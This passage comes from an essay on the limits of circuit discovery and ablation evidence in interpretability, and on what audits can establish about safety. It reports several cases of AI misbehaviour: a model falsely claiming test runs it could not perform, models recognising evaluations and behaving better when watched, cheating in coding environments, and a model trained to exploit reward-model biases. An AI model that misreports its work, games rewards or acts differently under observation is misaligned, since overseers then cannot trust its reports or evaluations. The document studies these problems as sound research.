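A counting argument also gives a reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that 20 connections each add a whole number from 1 to 100 to the right answer's score, and that any subset of them counts as a circuit. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, but every total lies between 0 and 2,000, so there are at most 2,001 different totals. Since 1,048,576 divided by 2,001 is slightly more than 524, the pigeonhole principle implies that at least 525 subsets add the same amount to the score.

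Chen and colleagues extend this to a transformer by assuming that the effects of connections on the logits approximately add up. Real contributions aren't whole numbers, so the proof rounds them to the nearest multiple of a small number $\delta$. A circuit also affects many logits on many test inputs, so its effect is a list of $D$ numbers instead of one. If a circuit has $s$ connections and none of them changes any of these numbers by more than $B$, the number of different rounded lists is at most

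$$K = \Big(\Big\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \Big\rceil + 1\Big)^{D}.$$

If there are more than $K$ circuits of this size, two of them must have nearly the same effect on every test input. The small differences between them won't change the answer if the right answer's logit leads by $\gamma$ and every logit changes by less than $\gamma/2$.

Two circuits can have the same total effect and still be almost identical. For example, one might replace a connection that contributes 30 with two that contribute 10 and 20, and share all the others. The proof guarantees low overlap only under the further assumption that the circuits with nearly the same effect outnumber those that overlap heavily with any one of them.

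It also doesn't follow that either circuit matches the model. The 525 subsets match each other, but their total could be far from that of all 20 connections. The proof assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the test gets longer, because $D$ is an exponent. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and MLP, which gives 156 connections in GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if each test sentence allowed only two rounded results, a test of 156 sentences would have at least as many possible lists of results as there are circuits. The argument makes it unsurprising that many circuits pass a short test, but it doesn't establish how many would pass a long one.

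### Asking circuits to match more of the output

If some circuits pass only because the test is easy, the circuits that pass a stricter test should be more alike. Chen and colleagues tried this with another search method, Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to do the Mary-and-John task, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On a task of completing code documentation, the lowest overlap rose from 10.9% to 34.4% under the stricter test.

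The researchers think that the stricter target makes circuits look artificially stable, because the circuits have to keep connections unrelated to choosing between the two names. This is probably true of some connections, but the looser target also allows solutions like the three-connection path, which ranks the right name above the wrong one in an unusual way. The stricter target reduces the variety of circuits but doesn't remove it, since the overlap is still only 34%.

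Some of the variety in circuits comes from the search method. ACDC tests connections one at a time and has no randomness once its settings are fixed. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, 174 of the 608 connections found in at least one run were found in every run. The model was the same each time, so the circuits differed because of the testing order.

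### Different circuits for rare and common words

A direct test of the claim that different parts mean different computations is to run a circuit on inputs other than the ones it came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and must then produce the target. The rule is the same for all words, but the researchers drew them from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the model's training text, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

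In the largest model, two circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, while circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 38.5%. The difference was small in all five models, though statistically reliable. Someone who ran the search only once per band might therefore easily mistake variation between searches for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

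Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in only one condition and added them to the ones that all five conditions shared. If these extra connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with their own words. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on its own condition}}.$$

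A transfer efficiency near 0% would mean that the connections are specialised, and 100% would mean that they help equally on their own words and on the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own words and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest value was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

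The researchers call this mismatch phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised but their differences don't correspond to different computations. The small advantage on a circuit's own words disappeared when they used zero ablation instead of resampling. This is weaker evidence for the three largest models, because their circuits hardly worked under zero ablation. The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last token from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another. The model then gave the first run's answer almost exactly as often as when both runs used words from the same band.

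A further result helps explain why 20 circuits had only 11 connections in common. In the largest Pythia model, the connections shared by all five conditions recovered only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. But in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. If several interchangeable connections can serve the same step, each search may keep a different one, and a connection missing from even one circuit is not in the intersection. A connection that each search independently finds 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. So an intersection that shrinks as more circuits are compared is weak evidence that the circuits have little in common.

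A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Connections specific to one frequency band again helped nearly as much in the other bands, with transfer efficiencies of 94–99%.

These results show that different circuits can implement the same computation, but the paper's title, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, goes further than the evidence. Suppose a model had two redundant ways of copying and used both on every input. Circuits from any band could then include parts of either, and all of them would transfer. Transfer tests can detect whether a model switches mechanisms between conditions, but not whether it uses redundant mechanisms on each input. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the model has several independent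 routes.

### Checking that the test can find two mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference that existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. When the prompt began with one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it. When it began with the other cue, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a memorised table.

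Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLPs from those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 79% | 21% |
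| Accuracy when one circuit does the other's test | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The test required choosing between the two rules' answers, so 57.7% is close to guessing. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, compared with 81–97% between rare and common words. These results are good evidence that the method can find separate mechanisms. But the models were tiny and had a cue indicating which rule to use, and naturally occurring mechanisms in a language model may be much harder to separate.

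### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

The results also depend on what a researcher keeps when testing a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps only those two connections, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, because connections that the search never selected add to its accuracy. In the largest Pythia model, the connections that all five conditions shared had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

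Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure, and it is clearly the right one for claims about particular connections. Source-level evaluation is coarser and tests whether the components are enough if they can communicate freely. The two circuits for Mary and John overlap by 64% in their components and 4% in their connections, so whether they look fairly similar or almost unrelated depends on whether we ask about components or connections.

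### When variants of one task need different circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied the opposite mistake, which is to find one circuit and conclude that there is one mechanism. They mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box, in equal numbers, and searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit. These are the faithfulness scores:

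| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each separate task is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search mostly combined the two circuits, which can't be seen from the faithfulness scores.

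The same could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing, for example, the number of people in a sentence, the active voice to the passive, or names to single letters. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and tested it on related variants of the same task. The shortfall when the circuit for variant $i$ does variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

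where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits, and $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. They counted a failure if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test sets could explain. For 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred as follows:

| | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects and boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
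| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

This seems to contradict the results on rare and common words, but the results from the most comparable task agree with them. Continuing a repeated sequence is essentially the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and all nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred in both directions. Changing which words a model copies is also a much smaller change than adding a third person to a sentence.

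The two studies also set different thresholds. In the copying experiment, a circuit's extra connections helped slightly more with its own words in all five models. The difference was statistically significant, but Bayat Makou and colleagues treat it as negligible because it was only 1.6–2.9 percentage points. Under a rule that treats any shortfall larger than chance variation as a failure of transfer, a difference that small could count as one.

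The 86 pairs that transfer in one direction are the hardest to interpret. In one such pair, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three. The harder variant may use the same mechanism with extra steps. The copying circuits showed a similar asymmetry. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. Size can't explain the asymmetry in the 86 pairs, because those circuits were all the same size, but one circuit in a pair could still include what the other needs.

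The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Rai and colleagues found further support by grouping examples according to which connections mattered for each one, without using the variant labels. For all seven pairs, the two variants mostly ended up in different groups. For four of the seven, the circuits found on these groups also split cleanly by which variant they worked for. For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones.

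Some differences may have no natural boundary. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But transfer declined gradually with distance along the list, so it is hard to say where one mechanism would end and another begin. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' mixture of three retrieval mechanisms, whose weights change with position, would also make the change gradual. However, it doesn't fully fit, because they found that the two ends of a list rely on the same mechanism.

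### Overlap, transfer and algorithm

These studies use different tests of whether two circuits are the same mechanism. The simplest is structural overlap, and it performs poorly:

| | Overlap of connections | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words (largest Pythia) | 37% | 97% of the gain carries over |
| Copying rule and memorised table | 21% | None of the gain carries over |
| First and eighth objects in a list (Qwen2.5-7B) | 41% | Faithfulness is 0.93 on the first and 0.27 on the eighth |

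The circuits for rare and common words overlap slightly less than the circuits for the first and eighth objects, but only the rare-word and common-word circuits are interchangeable. This comparison is rough because the models and search methods differ. Among the 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions and 55% for pairs that transferred in only one. It was 45% for the seven pairs that didn't transfer at all, so overlap gives some indication of whether circuits transfer.

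Overlap also depends on the search method and on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. If overlap determined whether two mechanisms were the same, the two circuits for the same task would count as more different than the circuits for different tasks.

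When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, a typical circuit for one example shared 89% of its parts with the circuit for the whole task, compared with 4% when the parts were single neurons. But the larger parts weren't specific to a task. With the same method, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The neurons were much more specific. Whether two examples seem to use the same mechanism can therefore depend on the size of the parts being compared.

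The same parts can perform different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others in which a head that copies names kept its role across sentence templates but carried different internal signals.

Transfer is a better test because it measures what a circuit does. If neither of two circuits works on the other's inputs, they probably differ in something that matters. Successful transfer is less informative, because a circuit that contains two mechanisms will transfer to inputs that need either, as the mixture of addition and boxes shows, and so will a circuit made from interchangeable parts of redundant mechanisms. Transfer also can't distinguish two circuits that do the whole task by different methods, since each would pass the other's test.

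To tell whether two circuits are different mechanisms, we need to compare the algorithms they implement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Many circuits can implement one algorithm, so the paper compares families of implementations instead of single circuits.

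In practice, they start with two models and create variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then ask whether a variant's internal activations resemble those of the model it came from more than those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, each should be closer about half the time. The score, which they call congruity, is

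$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, each with one comparison for each model, and $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the variant's own model was at least as close. After 10 rounds, or 20 comparisons, $s = 10$ gives a score of 1, and $s = 19$ gives 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 versions of each. Congruity was high between versions of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score reflects how similar two algorithms are as well as whether they are the same.

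They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the Mary-and-John task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

The method could in principle compare two circuits in the same model, but these experiments compared separate models. The method also relies on the variants being a fair sample of all the ways to implement an algorithm. A variant made by changing unimportant parts of a model may resemble that model for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Two models with the same algorithm would then look different.

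Under this definition, whether two mechanisms are the same depends on the level of detail at which we describe them, and no measurement can remove that dependence. At the coarsest level, an interpretation specifies only which output follows from which input, so any two models that give the same answers are equivalent. An interpretation at the finest level specifies every weight, which makes almost no two models equivalent. In arithmetic, the heuristics and the Clock look like rivals mainly because they describe the computation at different levels. For the two Mary-and-John circuits, an intermediate level would be useful, because we would want to know whether both circuits detect the repeated name and suppress it. We can't determine that from their 4% overlap.

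Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control a model. This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. XOR has only four possible inputs, so 85 circuits that get all four right must give the same output on every input. But two circuits in a language model can give the same outputs on every sentence in a test set and different outputs on a sentence outside it.

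## What audits and removal experiments can establish about safety

That uncertainty matters most when someone uses a circuit or an ablation to argue that a model is safe. Such arguments often rely on one of these inferences:

- "We found the mechanism, so we know why the model does this."
- "Removing this part changed nothing, so it does not matter."
- "Removing this part stopped the behaviour, so the model can no longer do it."

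Inferences about safety from audits and removal experiments would be fairly reliable if every behaviour had a single mechanism. Since many behaviours have several, each inference needs extra premises, which the experiment behind it often doesn't test.

### "We found the mechanism, so we know why the model does this"

This inference assumes that the mechanism exists in the model, not just in the researchers' description of it, and that it accounts for most of the behaviour on the inputs that matter.

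The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku only partly met these conditions. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of prompts, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On almost every prompt they investigated, the model used several routes in parallel. Some of the indirect influences in a graph may not exist in the original model.

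They warn that the method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so an audit that finds no problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and the audit has a 25% chance of exposing such a goal. (The 25% figure is invented. The share of prompts with a satisfying graph isn't a detection rate.) If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 7.7%. If the audit had a 95% chance of exposing the goal, the probability would fall to about 0.6%.

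Newer tools cover more text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a token into an explanation in words. An AI investigator used it to look for places where these explanations differed from what the model wrote. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version had won decisively in test runs. The model could not run code, and the explanations for the words of that report described an invented experiment.

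A readout like this is useful to an auditor, but it describes what an activation represents and doesn't identify the components that produced the answer. Anthropic also applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how often something similar is hidden in unflagged transcripts. Reading the model's written reasoning can't supply the missing information, because that reasoning is only one of the routes to an answer.

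### Good averages and bad single cases

A circuit with high average faithfulness can still fail badly on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists the inputs on which known circuits differ most from the full model. One task is to complete a Python function's documentation by naming its parameters in order. In one of the worst cases, the next parameter was "node". The full model gave "node" a logit of 21.3, about 4 more than any other word, but the circuit ranked "file" higher.

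"File" was a parameter of a different function, which supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. In another of the worst cases, the full model correctly preferred "names", but the circuit preferred "image", which also came from the replacement function. So on these inputs, the parts outside the circuit could determine the answer. Not every task showed such failures. When the task was to complete a year later than 1694, the model and the circuit both chose 1695 even in one of the worst cases.

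*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit's agreement with the model on a single input is also weak evidence. Suppose three connections contribute +3.5, +1.5 and −1.5 to the margin, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with only the first connection matches the model exactly. Adding the second raises the circuit's margin to 5, so the match gets worse even though the circuit contains more of the real mechanism. The paper therefore recommends a pessimistic score for single inputs, which can only improve as the circuit grows.

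How much of a mechanism researchers find also depends on the faithfulness they demand. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits for the Mary-and-John task in two versions of a model, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to disrupt it. These are the numbers of connections they needed:

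| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The two versions needed the same number of connections to reproduce 85% of the behaviour. An auditor who stopped there would judge them equally simple and leave out most of the connections needed to reproduce the last part of the ordinary model's behaviour.

### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

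Another common way to show that one has found a mechanism is to remove a group of neurons and see whether the answer changes. Goodfire did this with a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the villain who kills Simba's father. When the company removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 91%.

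In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to test them all.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons mainly by how much the margin fell when they were set to zero, and then ran a series of checks:

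| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Set all 12 neurons to zero | Margin falls by 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | Almost no change |
| Add up the effects of single neurons | Predicts the effects of subsets almost perfectly |
| Rephrase the questions | The strongest subsets stay the strongest |
| Ask ten new questions about capitals | Margin falls by 24% |
| Use the neurons' values from other capital questions | Almost no change |

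These neurons' activations hardly vary between questions. An activation typically has a size of 2.53 and differs from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about Paris in particular. Without the last check, one would probably conclude that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

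A signal that is the same on every question will also be the same on the next ten, so the success on new questions is expected here and does not count in the group's favour as it normally would.

### From Scar to Simba

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba, the bridge entity, and the second to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these and kept the 10 or 11 that each model could answer with a clear enough margin. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). A subset counts as sufficient if patching it makes the model prefer the bridge entity to the right answer:

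| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 neurons are sufficient | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The written answer then begins with the bridge entity | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| 12 random neurons are sufficient | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest sufficient subset, *Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Neurons in the smallest sufficient subset, all questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
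| Two sufficient subsets share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Unlike in the first experiment, the effect of these neurons depends on the question. A group typically shifted the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on its own question, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 times on a different one. Patching typically raised the logit of the bridge entity by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85–92% of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

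Two subsets with no neuron in common can each be sufficient to change the answer when patched without being redundant mechanisms, which would each have to be sufficient to produce the answer. Suppose the margin is 3 and patching each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 0.6. Patching any six neurons lowers the margin by 3.6, which is enough to change the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into two sufficient subsets even though their effects are additive.

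The measured effects were also mostly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, although a subset's effect was on average smaller than that sum. Few pairs of neurons interacted noticeably.

If the neurons' effects are roughly additive, separate sufficient subsets should be more common when the model is less confident, because a small margin takes fewer neurons to overturn. Across the three models, among the questions on which all 12 neurons together changed the answer, such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the comparison is only exploratory.

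Yavuz's evidence has other limits. The models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets by the margin without checking what the model then wrote. When Yavuz did check four sufficient subsets for the *Lion King* question, all four contained the same two neurons. The selection also favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could have missed some that matter only in combination. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's own 18 neurons, so we can't draw conclusions about them from this work. Even so, when removing a group of neurons changes an answer, we know only that removing that group is enough to change it.

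### "Removing this part changed nothing, so it does not matter"

This inference holds only if the removal worked, the measurement was sensitive enough, and nothing else made up for the loss. Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small fails the last condition because backups take over. In the capitals experiment, the removal missed its target. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions left in place the constant signal that the answer depends on, so almost nothing changed. Conditional co-ablation can reveal hidden backups, but only if researchers already know the main components.

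The same problem affects an important safety check. Developers test models in staged scenarios, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its safety argument on such an assessment, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". One remedy is to suppress the model's internal signs of test recognition and run the test again. If the model still behaves well, this doesn't show that recognising the test made no difference, because the model may also recognise it through a mechanism that was not suppressed.

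In 2025, Anthropic suppressed features related to evaluations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, these features had become more active during the model's later training. Suppressing them made the model mention tests less often and sometimes led to more misaligned responses, meaning ones that go against what its developers intend.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports how often the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, excluding scenarios that mentioned a test. Anthropic found such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of them visible only in its activations, and a further 9.4% of turns were unclear. By comparison, it found signs of recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns of coding work inside the company.

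The researchers then ran suppression experiments on an earlier version of the model. They compared its activations on pairs of similar prompts to find three directions in the residual stream to suppress. These represented whether an agent recognises a test, whether someone is monitoring the output, and whether an agent behaves differently when observed. As a control, they also suppressed directions for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it.

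Suppressing the three relevant directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. Cooperation with harmful requests from users rose most. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

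This is somewhat reassuring, but we can't conclude that test recognition has no effect on power-seeking, because the suppression may have been incomplete. The evidence that it worked is that the model mentioned tests less often, but most signs of recognition never appeared in the text even without suppression. The researchers also had to keep the suppression fairly weak to avoid garbled output. And the card gives separate scores for each direction. If the model represents test recognition in several redundant ways, suppressing one at a time could leave the others to affect its behaviour.

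Cooperation with harmful requests may also have risen because the direction derived from prompts about tests overlaps with a general tendency to refuse suspicious requests. Suppressing that tendency would increase misuse whether or not the model detected the test. A control direction about trains can't rule this out, just as random neurons couldn't expose the problem in the capitals experiment. A better control would be a direction for suspicious requests unrelated to testing.

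### Checking that suppression can reveal a difference

A lack of change is stronger evidence if the same method has detected a known difference. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes such a check, in which researchers trained a model to include type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) in its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model act during a test as it would in ordinary use. This is good evidence that suppression can work, but a difference that researchers train into a model may be easier to remove than one that develops by itself and depends on several mechanisms.

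Intervening in both directions also helps. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that can suppress or induce test awareness. If two internal signals are each enough to make a model behave as if it were being tested, suppressing one may change nothing, but inducing either in a model that shows no awareness should change its behaviour. Similarly, damaging components and restoring them reveal different inputs to an OR gate.

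A result for one model may not hold for the next. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge with access to internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures rest on the judge's interpretation of the readouts, without an intervention to test it. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

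A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a coding environment in which models tend to cheat. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they don't show how often Fable 5.2 relies on subtler cues.

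### "Removing this part stopped the behaviour, so the model can no longer do it"

This inference assumes that the removed part was the only route to the behaviour. That assumption can fail, as one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases shows. They studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are systems that score answers during training. One of these biases was to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

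Features representing the reward models' biases supported this answer, but only weakly. Several other pathways supported it more strongly, through features that are active in any text about recipes. Yet suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". Invented logits show how this can happen:

| | Chocolate | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 4.5 |
| Bias features removed | 4 | 4.5 |
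| Bias features removed, in a prompt that favours chocolate a little more | 5 | 4.5 |

In this example, the bias features supply only 1 of the 5 units that support chocolate. An auditor who saw the answer change might conclude that the model no longer tended to recommend chocolate, although most of that support remained. The real intervention also pushed the features below zero, which can subtract more from a logit than they had ever added.

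If a model mentions tests less often, that evidence has the same weakness. The model may no longer recognise tests, or it may still recognise them without saying so.

A model can stop giving an answer because the information is gone or because the information no longer reaches the output. The difference matters most when a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge permanently. Barez and colleagues include concept erasure and knowledge editing among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the relation heads' contribution, the model gave the correct country for a landmark a very low probability, even though the subject heads that promote "Italy" for the Colosseum were still there. Someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that the model no longer stored the Colosseum's location.

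Information can also survive elsewhere in the model, such as in the redundant sets of neurons that Chen, Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2 or the deeper paths that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. An edit that disables only the known path could leave another available, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

If the removal only disconnected the knowledge from the output, further training might reconnect it. This prediction is based on how models seem to store facts, and testing it requires a comparison model that never had the knowledge. Suppose a model scores 90% on a quiz before the removal and 5% after it. Evaluators give the edited model and the comparison model the same further training, which doesn't include the quiz answers. If the edited model then scores 80% and the comparison model scores 15%, most of the knowledge must still have been in the edited model's weights.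 If both score 15%, the removal probably worked, at least against that kind of training.

The comparison model should be as similar as possible in every other respect, since a model that knows a lot about a subject can more easily infer the missing facts. Evaluators would also need to try more than one kind of further training, because the first might fail to reconnect whatever knowledge remains.

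### Tests for each inference

These tests address the main ways in which the three inferences can fail:

| Inference | Possible error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| We found the mechanism | It matches the model only on average | Search for the inputs on which the two differ most |
| | It carries nothing specific to the question | Replace its activations with those from similar questions |
| | Other parts contribute as much | Remove it from the intact model and measure what is left |
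| Removing it changed nothing | The removal was incomplete | Look for the removed information in later activations |
| | Something else compensated | Remove likely substitutes together, and restore each part alone in a damaged run |
| | The measurement was too coarse | Report the change in the margin for each input |
| Removing it stopped the behaviour | The removal did unrelated damage | Remove something similar that should have no effect |
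| | Another route still supports it | Vary the prompts and measure the remaining support |
| | The knowledge is still in the weights | Retrain, and compare with a model that never had it |

Yavuz also recommends reporting the sizes of all the sufficient subsets and the margin before the intervention. This is sensible, because a finding that 12 neurons changed the answer means much less if the model was already close to changing it.

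No explanation of a large model is likely to pass all these tests, but a partial explanation can still be useful. The model trained to exploit reward models is a good example. It often followed a poem with an unrequested rhyme about the poem. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of starting such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model also tended to add advice to vote or to call the emergency services. Of 50 sampled answers, 56% contained the advice to vote and 42% the advice to call, and suppression reduced these to 0% and 6%. Lindsey and colleagues found these features and reduced the behaviour without a complete explanation of the model.

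How complete an explanation has to be depends on the claim it supports. If an audit finds a mechanism for deceiving users and an intervention confirms it, the developer has a problem to fix, even if the audit missed other mechanisms. If the audit finds nothing, its value depends almost entirely on how likely it was to find such a mechanism if one existed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Developers can reduce this risk by training hidden goals into test models and counting how many the auditors find, although goals that arise by accident may be harder to detect.

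## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Audits and removal experiments test a model on a limited set of inputs, but in use it will also receive inputs unlike any of them. Suppose two mechanisms give the same answers on all familiar inputs but different answers on others. A model's accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show which mechanism it has learned. If it has learned both, removing either one may leave its answers on familiar inputs unchanged, so a removal experiment may not show which mechanism will determine the model's answer when the two differ.

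Strings of brackets give a simple example. Suppose a model has to judge whether a string is valid. In training, every valid string is properly nested and every invalid one has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. These are the verdicts of three simple rules:

| String | Equal counts | Proper nesting | First symbol is "(" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| "())(()" | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
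| ")(" | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| "(()" | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

The counting and nesting rules give the same answer for "(())" and "(()", which are like the training strings. They give different answers for the other two strings, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The first-symbol rule fails on "(()", so a model that does well on familiar strings can't be using it alone.

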